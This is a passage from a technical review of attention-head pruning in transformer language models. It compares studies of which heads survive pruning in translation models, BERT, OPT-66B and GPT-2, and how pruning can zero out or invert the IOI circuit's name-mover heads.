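The constant λ sets the penalty for keeping a head. If λ is 0.01, closing a gate that was certain to be open reduces the penalty by 0.01. This lowers the total loss if the translation loss rises by 0.004, but not if it rises by 0.03. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either almost always open or almost always closed, so the remaining heads could run as an ordinary transformer.

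The researchers measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on overlap with reference translations. On one English-Russian dataset, the encoder lost only 0.15 BLEU when it kept 10 of its 48 heads. On film subtitles, it lost 0.25 BLEU with only 4 heads. When 17 heads remained, they still covered every function that Voita and colleagues had identified. With fewer heads, some took on a second function. For example, positional heads began to track syntactic relations too. The researchers had frozen the decoder, which writes the translation, so it could not compensate for the missing heads.

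The penalty itself favors this outcome. If two heads do the same job, closing one barely affects performance, while closing both may reduce it a lot, so the best trade-off keeps about one head per useful function. However, the classification covers only where the heads attend, not what they copy.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In the encoder of a larger translation model, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and in 4 of those 8 cases the translations improved. For most layers, one head was enough. The clearest exception was the last layer in which the decoder attends to the encoder's output, where keeping only the best head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

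To remove many heads at once, they ranked them by an importance score:

I = average over texts of |∂L/∂ξ|

Here L is the model's loss and ξ is a multiplier on the head's output, normally 1 and set to 0 to remove the head. The derivative measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in ξ. Michel (2020) explains in *Are sixteen heads really better than one?* that this approximates how much the loss would change if the head were removed, and that one forward and backward pass per text gives the score for every head. Taking the absolute value before averaging keeps increases and decreases in loss on different texts from cancelling. If removing a head would raise the loss by 0.2 on one text and lower it by 0.2 on another, the plain average is 0, but the importance is 0.2.

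The score, like ablating one head at a time, underrates heads that can stand in for each other. This may partly explain why Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance fell noticeably. Voita and colleagues, who trained the model during pruning, removed 60% of the heads in a whole translation model and lost 0.24 BLEU. Michel and colleagues did not classify the heads that remained, so their experiment shows that many heads can be removed but not which functions survive.

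### Random pruning

If a model depends on its readable heads, removing heads at random should do much more harm than choosing carefully which to remove. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads at random and then fine-tuned the models, averaging results over three random selections for each setting. Translation models lost at most 0.15 BLEU with 60% of their heads removed, and BERT lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average over four tasks with half removed. But with 90% removed, BERT's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 75.1% on MNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

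Voita and colleagues found that some locations, such as the lower self-attention layers of the decoder, retained more heads than others. Budhraja and colleagues compared models that kept more heads in the supposedly important layers with models that kept more in the other layers. Neither choice was consistently better. With half the heads removed, keeping more in the important layers gave 29.01 BLEU, and keeping more in the other layers gave 29.35. With 75% removed, the scores were 28.48 and 28.35, respectively.

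Budhraja and colleagues randomly chose which heads to prune within each layer, so their experiments tested whether a head's location predicts its importance. They never compared a model that kept its positional and syntactic heads with one that lost them. Their results therefore support a narrower claim than their conclusion that interpreting attention heads is little help in pruning them.

Both groups trained the same 144-head architecture on 2.5 million English-Russian sentence pairs, so their results allow a rough comparison between learned and random selection of heads. The table gives the change in BLEU from each group's own full model (29.6 for Voita and colleagues, 29.09 for Budhraja and colleagues).

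| Heads removed | Learned gates (Voita and colleagues) | Same number of heads per layer, trained from scratch (Voita and colleagues) | Random removal and fine-tuning (Budhraja and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 to +0.29 |
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 to −0.10 |
| 75% | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 to −0.61 |
| About 82% | −0.70 | −1.19 | −2.14 to −1.12 |

With up to 60% of heads removed, learned selection does no better than a good random selection. At 82%, even the best random selection loses considerably more than learned selection does. The groups used different training schedules, so small gaps mean little, but the trend suggests that the choice of heads matters mainly when few remain.

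Redundancy could explain this, since Voita and colleagues found several heads for the same syntactic relation. If three heads share a function and half of all heads are removed at random, at least one of the three survives with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. If 82% are removed, the probability falls to 1 − 0.82³, or 45%. Random pruning can therefore preserve most functions at moderate ratios, and fine-tuning can repair some of the remaining damage. At 82%, though, random pruning did about as badly as training from scratch or worse, so the surviving heads' old functions may have helped little.

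### Are BERT's surviving heads the readable ones?

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, directly examined the parts of BERT that remained after pruning. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks and used Michel and colleagues' importance score to remove heads and MLPs while the model kept at least 90% of its performance. For each of these "good" sub-networks, they also built a random one of the same size and a "bad" one made mostly from the parts that pruning had discarded. They then reset all three to the original pre-trained weights and fine-tuned them again.

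The random sub-networks mostly did as well as the good ones. Even the bad ones averaged 0.67 across the tasks, compared with 0.52 for a randomly pruned BERT with random initial weights. Many different sets of BERT's heads are therefore sufficient for these tasks after retraining, so a head's survival in one of them is weak evidence that the head is indispensable.

The heads that remained also varied from run to run. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure five times for each task, changing only the random starting weights of the small output layer added for that task. Agreement between the runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences could determine which were removed first.

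To see whether the survivors were interpretable, the researchers trained an image classifier to sort attention maps into five patterns. Four were simple:

- attention to adjacent tokens
- attention to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the start of the text and the ends of sentences
- a combination of those two
- attention spread evenly over a sentence

They treated everything else as potentially linguistic. The correlation between a head having such a map and surviving in all five runs was practically zero, at 0.015, or 0.025 when they also accounted for the size of the vectors each head copied.

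This contradicts Voita and colleagues less than it seems to. They count attention to an adjacent token as a readable function, while Prasanna and colleagues count it as a simple pattern with no interesting linguistic content. Many of the important heads in BERT had this pattern, so the two studies agree that such heads often survive but disagree about whether to call them interpretable. Prasanna and colleagues found no preference in BERT for heads with more complex attention maps, but they acknowledge that their test for such heads was crude, since a complicated map need not have any linguistic meaning.

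### What could reconcile the results

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that the answer also depends on whether the other heads can adapt. Disabling a head while leaving the rest fixed, as Michel and colleagues did, measures how much the current model relies on it. An earlier study of BERT that used this approach found that the most important head in a layer was usually not interpretable. When a model is trained to use fewer heads and all of them can adapt, as in Voita and colleagues' experiment, the remaining heads tend to have interpretable functions.

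Wen and colleagues see a drawback in each method. Disabling a single head tests the model under conditions it was not trained for. Pruning lets the other heads adapt, but if they adapt too much, they no longer correspond one-to-one with the original heads, and a remaining head with an interpretable function may have acquired that function during pruning. On this view, Voita and colleagues' result is good evidence that a small translation encoder benefits from positional and syntactic functions, but weaker evidence that the heads that originally had those functions were the important ones.

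Adaptation alone cannot explain why the results differ, because Budhraja and colleagues also let their models adapt. They fixed the selection of heads before this training, whereas gates let selection and training influence each other. Most of their comparisons also kept enough heads for redundancy to hide a poor choice. The task probably matters too. A translation encoder has to convey the order and grammatical role of every word, which gives positional and syntactic heads an obvious use. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that BERT's tasks are easy enough for almost any sufficiently large model to learn, in which case many sets of heads would work. None of these studies applied both selection procedures to one model and compared which functions survived, so Wen and colleagues' explanation is still a conjecture.

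Their own experiments raise a problem for both sides. They trained small transformers to copy sequences of brackets exactly. One four-layer model reached more than 96% accuracy, and several of its layers had attention patterns that were easy to read, such as attending only to closing brackets. Those patterns don't help with copying, because the residual stream already carries each token forward. On a different task, predicting the next bracket in a balanced sequence, they proved that a two-layer transformer can make optimal predictions even if its attention is spread uniformly. Counting the surviving heads with readable attention maps therefore does not show how many useful functions a model has kept, since such heads may do nothing useful and a head with an unreadable map may be essential.

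### BERT before and after pruning

In *VTrans*, Dutta, Gupta and Agarwal (2024) trained masks that could remove heads, neurons, hidden dimensions and entire layers from BERT, while also training the shrinking model to match the full one. They then compared attention in the full model with attention in a pruned model half its size that performed equally well on SST-2, a task of judging whether a movie review is positive or negative.

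The remaining heads gave much less attention to special tokens and punctuation. Average attention also shifted from the current token to the previous and next ones. The pruned heads often focused on a special token, on the current token or on common words such as "the", or spread their attention widely. Many researchers suspect that attending to a special token is a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. If so, pruning mostly removed heads that were idle on this task.

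The average can change even if no individual head does. Suppose a model has 12 heads, of which 8 give 0.9 of their attention to special tokens and 4 give 0.1. The average is 0.63. If pruning removes six of the first kind and leaves the other heads unchanged, the average falls to 0.37. The examples of removed heads suggest that selection accounts for at least part of the shift in BERT, but the surviving heads were also trained further and may have changed. Separating the two effects would require comparing each surviving head's attention map with its own earlier map.

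Dutta and colleagues also used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the heads differed from one another. In the full BERT model, heads in neighboring layers formed tight clusters. In the pruned model, they were more spread out, as would be expected if pruning had removed near-duplicates. But pruning also removed every attention head in the last of the model's 12 layers, so these differences may be partly due to reduced depth rather than narrowing alone.

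Results from one task cannot show which heads are generally worth keeping. When Dutta and colleagues pruned only heads, 30% of them were enough for SST-2. Sentiment often depends on short phrases such as "not good", so neighboring tokens may be unusually useful for this task. Prasanna and colleagues found the opposite trend for special tokens. The BERT heads that survived in all five of their runs attended to special tokens and punctuation more often than BERT's heads did overall. On three tasks, the pattern was still common after they adjusted for how much the heads copied. They mention that the pattern seemed important for QNLI, MRPC and QQP, which all require comparing two texts, so the token separating the texts could be a useful reference point. However, MNLI also compares two texts and relied on the pattern less, so the type of task cannot fully explain the difference. The pruning methods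 also differed.

### Induction heads in a 66-billion-parameter model

These models are all small, but Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, pruned OPT-66B, which has 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608 in total. They tested it on 14 tasks, including commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, with up to five solved examples in the prompt. They used the same kind of importance score as Michel and colleagues and removed about 70% of the heads, without retraining, before average accuracy fell much.

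That figure comes from ranking the heads separately for each task. With a single ranking for all 14 tasks and five examples in the prompt, average accuracy fell from 59% to 58% with half the heads removed, to 57% with 60% removed, and to 53% with 70% removed.

Bansal and colleagues then measured how removing heads affected induction. They used repeated random tokens, as in the standard induction test, but scored prefix matching and copying separately. Prefix matching means attending to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and copying means raising the logit of the attended token. They summed each score across all heads and tracked how much of each total remained as they removed heads, starting with the least important.

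Removing the 20% of heads that mattered least for the tasks left much of the prefix-matching total in place, and the total fell sharply only after 40% were removed. The less important heads therefore tended to be poor at prefix matching, which supports the view that heads with a recognizable function are worth keeping. The copying total, however, fell steadily from the start, so many unimportant heads could copy.

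But between 40% and 60%, when the prefix-matching total was falling sharply, accuracy with the shared ranking fell only from 58% to 57%. OPT-66B seems to have lost much of its capacity for induction with almost no effect on these tasks. Some of the lost capacity may have been redundant, or the tasks may not have needed it.

The total is also an imperfect measure of what the pruned model can do, because it apparently adds up head scores measured in the intact model. If pruning has removed the previous-token head that an induction head relies on, the induction head still counts toward the total but may no longer work. Bansal and colleagues claim only that induction heads overlap with the important heads, not that they cause success on the tasks.

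Head importance was more consistent across tasks than Prasanna and colleagues' results might suggest. With no examples in the prompt, the 30% of heads most important for the reading task ReCoRD included 71% of the top 30% for the reasoning task COPA and 76% of the top 30% for Winogrande, another reasoning task. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 30%. But full rankings for different tasks were only weakly to moderately correlated, between 0.15 and 0.47 with five examples. One likely reason for the greater consistency is that Bansal and colleagues used OPT-66B without fine-tuning, so there was no randomly initialized output layer to change which heads mattered.

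### Pruning by layer or by task

A simpler rule is to remove heads from the upper layers. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that these heads are typically less important. As tokens pass through the layers, their representations can become more alike. If the representations are nearly identical, their keys are too, so each query has almost the same dot product with every key. Softmax then produces nearly uniform weights, and the head can only average over the text.

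The conclusion follows only where the representations become nearly identical. In GPT-2 small, the name movers in layers 9 and 10 pick out one name from a whole sentence, so the tokens must still be distinguishable there. The evidence from pruning is mixed. *VTrans* removed heads mostly from BERT's later layers, but Budhraja and colleagues found no consistent difference between removing BERT's top attention layers and removing its bottom ones. In OPT-66B, the most important heads were mainly in the middle layers, while the heads with high prefix-matching scores were in the upper half. Pruning from the top could therefore remove well-understood functions even if average accuracy hardly changed.

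Pruning for one narrow task gives clearer results because researchers already know what some of the heads should do. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a method that removes everything a model does not need for one task. For Greater-Than in GPT-2, the method kept 3 of the 12 heads in the first layer and none in the second. That fits Hanna and colleagues' original circuit, in which no second-layer head carries the year, but not Faumi and Sumanathilaka's list, which includes second-layer head 1.5.

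The same method pruned a deeper model for IOI. Most of the surviving heads in layers 14 and 15 attended from the final position to the correct name, and those that also directly raised its score match the description of name movers. A few others attended to the repeated name. The paper calls these S-inhibitors when their direct logit attribution is negative, because it interprets them as suppressing the wrong answer. That is correct if the attribution measures their effect on the repeated name's own score, but if it measures their effect on the logit difference, a negative value means the head favors the wrong name.

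## Can a head survive pruning and still lose its function?

A head can keep all its weights and still behave differently after pruning, because its behavior depends on what it reads from the residual stream. In their study of pruned versions of GPT-2 small, Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe one that kept all 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Its name-mover heads attended to the wrong name, and the model preferred that name more than 80% of the time.

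### Twelve pruned models

Faumi and Sumanathilaka made 12 pruned models by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random. They did not retrain any of the models. To prune by magnitude, they scored each head by the norm of its query weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and each neuron by the norm of its input weights, then set the weights of the lowest-scoring units to zero. They tested the models on 300 IOI sentences and measured perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for children.

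Each cell gives IOI accuracy, the mean logit difference and perplexity. The intact model scores 94.8%, 2.94 and 11.5.

| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, by magnitude | 51.4%, 0.20, 23.4 | 45.7%, −0.20, 41.2 | 47.9%, −0.11, 83.8 |
| Heads, at random | 36.4%, −0.71, 140.1 | 31.0%, −0.59, 140.7 | 41.6%, −0.24, 538 |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 17.7%, −2.48, 74.6 | 33.7%, −1.32, 262 | 42.2%, −0.69, 18,934 |
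| Neurons, at random | 35.6%, −0.90, 102.1 | 38.2%, −0.50, 300 | 47.9%, −0.04, 1,126 |

The rows don't compare heads and neurons evenly, because removing 30% of the heads in GPT-2 small deletes about 8.5 million weights, while removing 30% of the neurons deletes about 17 million. Each head has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, and each neuron has 2 × 768 = 1,536.

Besides selecting different units, magnitude and random pruning also distribute the removals differently across layers. Magnitude pruning ranks units across the whole model, so it can remove most of one layer and very little of another, whereas random pruning removed the same share from every layer.

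### Zeroing: the heads are gone

When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed half the heads by magnitude, the direct contributions of the name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers fell to exactly zero. These heads are in the upper layers and tend to have small query weights, so magnitude pruning deletes them early. The researchers call this failure "zeroing".

Accuracy was then 45.7%. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to other parts of the model, which they think happen to favor the right name on most sentences. But the model was right on fewer than half, and its mean logit difference was slightly negative. Random guessing on 300 sentences would score between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time, so the model may have no remaining ability that needs explaining.

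With 30% of the heads removed, 16 of the circuit's 26 heads survived, including name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Head 9.9 gave 0.536 of its attention to the right name and 0.083 to the wrong one. The first figure is close to the average of 0.59 that Wang and colleagues found for name movers in the intact model. But the name movers as a group kept only 9.2% of their direct contribution. Head 9.9 had supplied 2.25 of the group's original 3.58, so either it now contributed much less or other name movers offset its contribution. In either case, its attention map shows little sign of the damage.

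### Inversion: the heads remain but favor the wrong name

Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude caused a different failure, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka call inversion. Head 9.6 gave 0.051 of its attention to the right name and 0.650 to the wrong one. For head 9.9, the figures were 0.123 and 0.600. Direct logit attribution shows how the contributions to the logit difference changed:

| Source | Intact model | 30% of neurons removed |
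|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.58 | −1.10 |
| Backup name movers | +0.43 | −0.51 |
| Negative name movers | −2.09 | +0.48 |
| S-inhibition heads | +0.38 | +0.08 |
| Everything else | +0.65 | −1.43 |
| Total | +2.94 | −2.48 |

(The last three rows partly follow from the others by subtraction, and rounding makes the first column add up to 2.95.)

The first three rows all changed sign, as expected if the heads still do the same thing to whatever name they attend to. In the example with Mary and John, the name movers now copy "John", which lowers the logit difference. The negative name movers now lower the score of "John", which raises the logit difference. Faumi and Sumanathilaka count the change in the negative name movers as part of the harm, but a positive contribution favors the right name, so these heads partly offset the error.

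Redirected attention explains only part of the result. The name movers' attention to the two names was roughly the reverse of normal, but their contribution was only 31% of its original size, so what they copied must also have become weaker or had less effect on the final scores. The four types of head in the table account for only −1.05 of the total −2.48. More than half of the preference for the wrong name comes from the rest of the model, which originally favored the right one. Some of this may be an indirect effect of the name movers, because later MLPs process what they write, but direct logit attribution cannot show that.

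### How damaged input redirects an intact head

Pruning neurons does not change a head's query and key matrices, but if it changes the residual stream they take as input, the head's attention map changes too.

In the intact model, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John" by writing to the stream from which the name movers compute their queries. Wang and colleagues found that these heads write two signals, one for the name itself and one for its position. Reversing only the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both, by patching in activity from sentences with the two roles swapped, lowered it to −3.16. An undamaged name mover can therefore favor the wrong name because it receives the wrong input.

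Suppose a name mover is processing the last token of a 15-token prompt that contains "Mary" once and "John" twice. Before softmax, its scores are 4 for each of the three names and 0 for the other 12 tokens. A working S-inhibition signal lowers the score of each "John" by 3, and a reversed signal lowers the score of "Mary" by 3 instead:

| S-inhibition signal | Attention to "Mary" | Attention to "John", both occurrences |
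|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Missing | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Reversed | 0.02 | 0.88 |

When the signal is missing, "John" gets twice as much attention as "Mary" because it appears twice. In the pruned model, the ratio of attention on "John" to attention on "Mary" was about 5 to 1 for head 9.9 and 13 to 1 for head 9.6. This suggests that something was actively directing these heads' attention to the wrong name, or that the heads had become worse at detecting "Mary". Another result from Wang and colleagues supports this. When they removed all four S-inhibition heads from their circuit, the logit difference fell to 0.24, which is almost no preference between the names and far from −2.48.

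Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not restore the original queries and keys separately, so their experiments do not show which of the two redirected the heads. However, damage to MLPs can reverse the model's preference. Wang and colleagues found that ablating the first MLP alone made the logit difference negative, while ablating any other single MLP had little effect.

Removing heads can also cause inversion. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the heads at random, the contributions of the surviving name movers and backup name movers again turned negative, though less strongly. Random pruning had removed some of the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads that supply information to later heads. Magnitude pruning mostly spared these and removed the output heads instead. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that inversion occurs when name movers survive but the information they receive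 is damaged. This explains the results better than whether heads or neurons were pruned.

Heavier pruning weakened the inversion. Accuracy rose from 17.7% with 30% of the neurons removed by magnitude to 33.7% with 50% removed and 42.2% with 70% removed, probably because the stream became too degraded for the heads to distinguish the names. The model with 70% of its neurons removed at random and the one with 70% of its heads removed by magnitude both scored 47.9%. The first still had every circuit head, but their signals were weaker, while the second had lost its output heads.

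### Why average entropy misses inversion

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also averaged several attention statistics over all heads:

| Model | Entropy | Weight on first token | Cosine with original maps (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.01 | 0.421 | 1 |
| 30% of heads removed by magnitude | 2.71 | 0.270 | 0.795 (0.330) |
| 70% of heads removed by magnitude | 3.56 | 0.098 | 0.524 (0.253) |
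| 30% of neurons removed by magnitude | 2.19 | 0.386 | 0.775 (0.090) |
| 30% of neurons removed at random | 1.64 | 0.521 | 0.894 (0.095) |

The inverted model's entropy is only slightly above normal, since a head's entropy barely changes if it gives 0.65 to "John" instead of "Mary".

Removing heads, by contrast, makes attention look much more diffuse, mostly because of how the researchers removed them. A head whose query and key weights are zero gives every available token the same score, so softmax spreads its attention evenly. On IOI, the removed heads gave 0.067 of their attention to the right name and 0.133 to the wrong one. This matches the 1/15 and 2/15 that uniform attention gives for a 15-token prompt where the wrong name appears twice. These heads also have no effect on the model, since their value and output weights are zero too.

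The removed heads can account for the whole increase in average entropy. Suppose ten heads each have an entropy of 2.0, and removing three of them raises the entropy of those three to 4.3. The average becomes (7 × 2.0 + 3 × 4.3) / 10 = 2.69, with the other seven unchanged. The measured value with 30% of heads removed was 2.71. For magnitude pruning, the increase at all three levels was between 2.2 and 2.3 times the share of heads removed, as expected if only the removed heads changed. The researchers would have had to average only the surviving heads to find out whether those heads became more diffuse.

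Cosine similarity does show a change in the inverted model. The mean is 0.775, slightly lower than for the model with 30% of its heads removed by magnitude, and the small standard deviation shows that nearly every head changed. This model's attention maps had therefore changed considerably, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe attention as comparatively intact after neuron pruning. By CKA, it was also the most damaged of the four models at 30%, with 0.698 compared with 0.801 to 0.941 for the others.

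### Greater-Than: damage to the MLPs

On the Greater-Than task, the MLPs make the comparison, so removing heads should do less harm. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the same 12 models on this task. They measured how often each model's top prediction was a valid ending, and the difference between the mean logits of the valid and invalid endings. The intact model's top prediction was valid 94.0% of the time, and its mean logit was 2.86 higher for valid endings than for invalid ones.

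| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, by magnitude | 66.1%, 1.20 | 53.5%, 0.92 | 17.7%, −0.09 |
| Heads, at random | 49.9%, 1.07 | 1.0%, 0.21 | 8.2%, 0.32 |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 0.2%, −0.58 | 0.0%, −0.37 | 0.0%, −0.42 |
| Neurons, at random | 33.8%, 0.42 | 0.0%, −0.42 | 0.0%, −0.12 |

Pruning half the heads by magnitude reduced IOI performance to chance but left Greater-Than partly working. Pruning neurons did much more damage. Faumi and Sumanathilaka explain that pruning neurons corrupts the input to the IOI circuit but removes the Greater-Than computation itself.

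That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out corrupted input as the cause here too. Hanna and colleagues found that most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10's MLP have almost no effect on Greater-Than when ablated individually, and that the ten most important ones together roughly perform the comparison. Removing 30% of the neurons could therefore leave many of the important ones intact while still damaging the information they receive. Pruning only the layers before the comparison would help separate the two effects.

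A model can have near-zero accuracy without following the opposite rule. With half the heads removed at random, valid endings had a higher mean logit than invalid ones, but the top prediction was valid only 1% of the time. A model that predicts "00" for every prompt would score 0%. IOI compares only two names, so a score well below 50% is much clearer evidence of a systematic preference for the wrong answer.

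### How far the results support the claims

The study's main warning about perplexity holds up. The inverted model has a lower perplexity than the model that lost 30% of its heads at random (74.6 versus 140.1), yet its IOI logit difference is much worse. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a larger model. Removing 30% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 0.74 to 0.41, while language modeling was the last ability to decline.

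However, the inversion is obvious from the model's accuracy on IOI, which fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, the lowest of all 12 models, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka write that it is only modestly reduced. An evaluation would miss the inversion only if it did not include IOI or a similar task.

None of the 12 models preserved the parent's behavior either. Even the best lost 93% of its IOI logit difference, and its perplexity doubled. The inverted model's perplexity was 6.5 times the parent's, so a developer would be unlikely to use it without further training. The study shows that models with poor outputs can fail in different ways internally, but not that a model can match its parent's outputs while its circuits are broken.

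The researchers' explanation of the inversion also contradicts their method. They write that magnitude pruning removes the largest neurons, which they think encode names and positions, but the method they describe removes the neurons with the smallest input weights. The second description matches the usual meaning of magnitude pruning, as in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023).

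If the pruning did remove the smallest neurons, there must be another explanation for the damage. A neuron with small input weights may still matter because it has a large bias or large output weights. It could add nearly the same amount to the residual stream for every token, and later components could depend on that constant. Setting the neuron to zero would remove that constant.

Another possible explanation is that magnitude pruning removed too much of one early layer. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct the intact model's residual stream from a limited set of learned features. At layer 1, the autoencoder's relative error was 0.44 for the intact model and 0.69 after random removal of 30% of neurons, but 155.87 after magnitude pruning. The large error would be consistent with heavy damage to the first MLP, whose ablation reversed the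 model's preference in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But the error fell to 79.20 when 70% of the neurons were removed, even though the model had become much worse overall, so the error is not a reliable measure of damage. Counting the neurons removed from each layer would be a more direct test.

The choice of pruning rule may also matter. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found that Wanda, which considers the size of each weight's inputs as well as the weight itself, preserved a model's internal features up to 3.7 times better than magnitude pruning. They also found that a feature's survival did not predict its causal importance.

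Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested only one small model on two tasks with artificial prompts. They also used a single random seed, which makes the random-pruning results particularly uncertain. Larger models could behave differently, but they may not compensate better for lost heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when pruning removed many of the heads most important for retrieving information from the prompt, larger models made up for less of the loss.

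### What recovery training might change

Inversion may be easier to repair than zeroing. An inverted circuit still has its heads, so training may only need to restore the information they read. After zeroing, other heads would have to learn the missing functions. Faumi and Sumanathilaka consider inversion the more dangerous failure because it is harder to detect, but they did not test whether it is easier to repair.

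An experiment without pruning offers some support. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on IOI sentences that ended with the wrong name. After five passes through the data, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Name mover 9.9 now raised the score of the wrong name, and negative name mover 11.10 lowered it, the same reversals that pruning caused. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanisms in the same heads. But the model had not lost any neurons, and it was trained only on IOI sentences. Ordinary recovery training uses more general text and would put less pressure on this function.

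Models can also recover from losing neurons, though the recovered function may move to different layers. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to recognize names of people, places and organizations. They then removed the half of its neurons most closely associated with place names. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then returned to 0.915 after retraining for two passes through the training data. The retrained model represented place names mainly in earlier layers.

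Recovery training could also make perplexity a worse guide to which functions have survived. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training repaired language modeling well but helped question answering much less. A pruned model could therefore regain a good perplexity while a specific function remained broken. DistilGPT-2's week of training may have had this effect. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that its perplexity looks reasonable although its IOI circuit has collapsed.

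## Which head functions survive when half the layers are removed?

DistilGPT-2 has half as many layers as GPT-2 small, and it kept some of its teacher's abilities and lost others. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested both models on IOI and Greater-Than, and Haskins and Adams tested them on continuing number sequences written as digits or as words.

| Task and measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
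| IOI, accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| IOI, mean logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-Than, top prediction valid | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater-Than, total probability on valid endings | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Sequence of digits, mean logit difference | 6.11 | 3.75 |
| Sequence of number words, mean logit difference | 3.81 | −1.64 |

For the sequences, the logit difference compares the correct next number with the last number in the prompt. After "four, five, six, seven", DistilGPT-2 tends to favor a second "seven" over "eight", by odds of about 5 to 1. On IOI, it favors the name that occurs twice.

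Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that depth explains the difference between their two tasks. In their account, a circuit survives if its critical steps fit into the student's six layers, as Greater-Than's do, and collapses if they do not. They present this as a possible explanation that needs testing on more models. The number-sequence results do not easily fit it. DistilGPT-2 can do only one of the digit and word versions, though both presumably need about the same number of steps, since Haskins and Adams included the word version to check that the heads that continue digits also work on words.

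### The heads behind Greater-Than and number sequences

Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that 87.7% of Greater-Than survived, which is the ratio of the two probabilities in the table. This is slightly too high, because a model that ignored the start year would still put some probability on valid endings. They give the gap between normal prompts and prompts with a corrupted year as 0.547. If that is GPT-2's gap, its probability on corrupted prompts was 0.308, and subtracting this baseline from both models' probabilities lowers the share that survived to 81%.

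The student's closest match for teacher head 9.1 is head 4.1. Their attention maps have a mean correlation of 0.945 and a median of 0.981. Both heads attend from the final position to the last two digits of the start year, though often weakly. For the year 1804, the teacher's head gave those digits 0.870 of its attention and the student's gave 0.871. In the other four examples that Faumi and Sumanathilaka list, both heads gave those digits less than 0.25. Most of their attention in those examples went elsewhere, so a shared attention sink could explain much of the correlation.

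Direct logit attribution provides separate evidence. Head 9.1 and the MLPs of layers 9 and 10 contribute most in the teacher, while head 4.1 and the MLPs of layers 4 and 5 contribute most in the student. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call 9.1 a comparison head, although in the original circuit it only carries the year. The distillation study did not trace the whole chain from start year to answer in the student, which it lists as a limitation.

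Haskins and Adams used a different task and found the same pair of heads. On sequences of digits, teacher head 9.1 and student head 4.1 both attend from the final position to the last number and raise the score of the number that comes next. Two other pairs supply information to these heads. Teacher head 4.4 and student head 2.4 link each number to the earlier ones, and teacher head 7.11 and student head 3.11 carry the numbers to the final position.

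Two other tests support these matches, in addition to the attention maps. Haskins and Adams patched activity from intact sequences into runs on scrambled ones. Teacher head 7.11 recovered 8.3 times as much of the logit difference as the next best head in its layer, and for student head 3.11 the ratio was 6.4. Haskins and Adams also converted each head's output into scores for possible next tokens. The correct next number was among the top five for 87% of prompts with teacher head 9.1 and 97% with student head 4.1, compared with 3% for the average teacher head and 5% for the average student head.

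In the same test, however, the last number in the prompt, which would be a wrong answer, was among the top five for 59% of prompts with the teacher's head but only 4% with the student's. So the two heads attend to the same token, but their outputs partly differ, and the student's head is more specialized.

Haskins and Adams could not find a student counterpart for the teacher's head 1.5, which links each number to the one before it and repeated words to their earlier occurrences. Ablating this head lowers the teacher's logit difference by 28%. They suggest that compression removed the function to save capacity because it matters little for most tasks.

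### Remapping or inheritance?

Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the move from 9.1 to 4.1 as active remapping, which suggests that distillation rebuilt the teacher's mechanism at a suitable depth. A simpler possibility is that Hugging Face placed the mechanism at 4.1 before training began.

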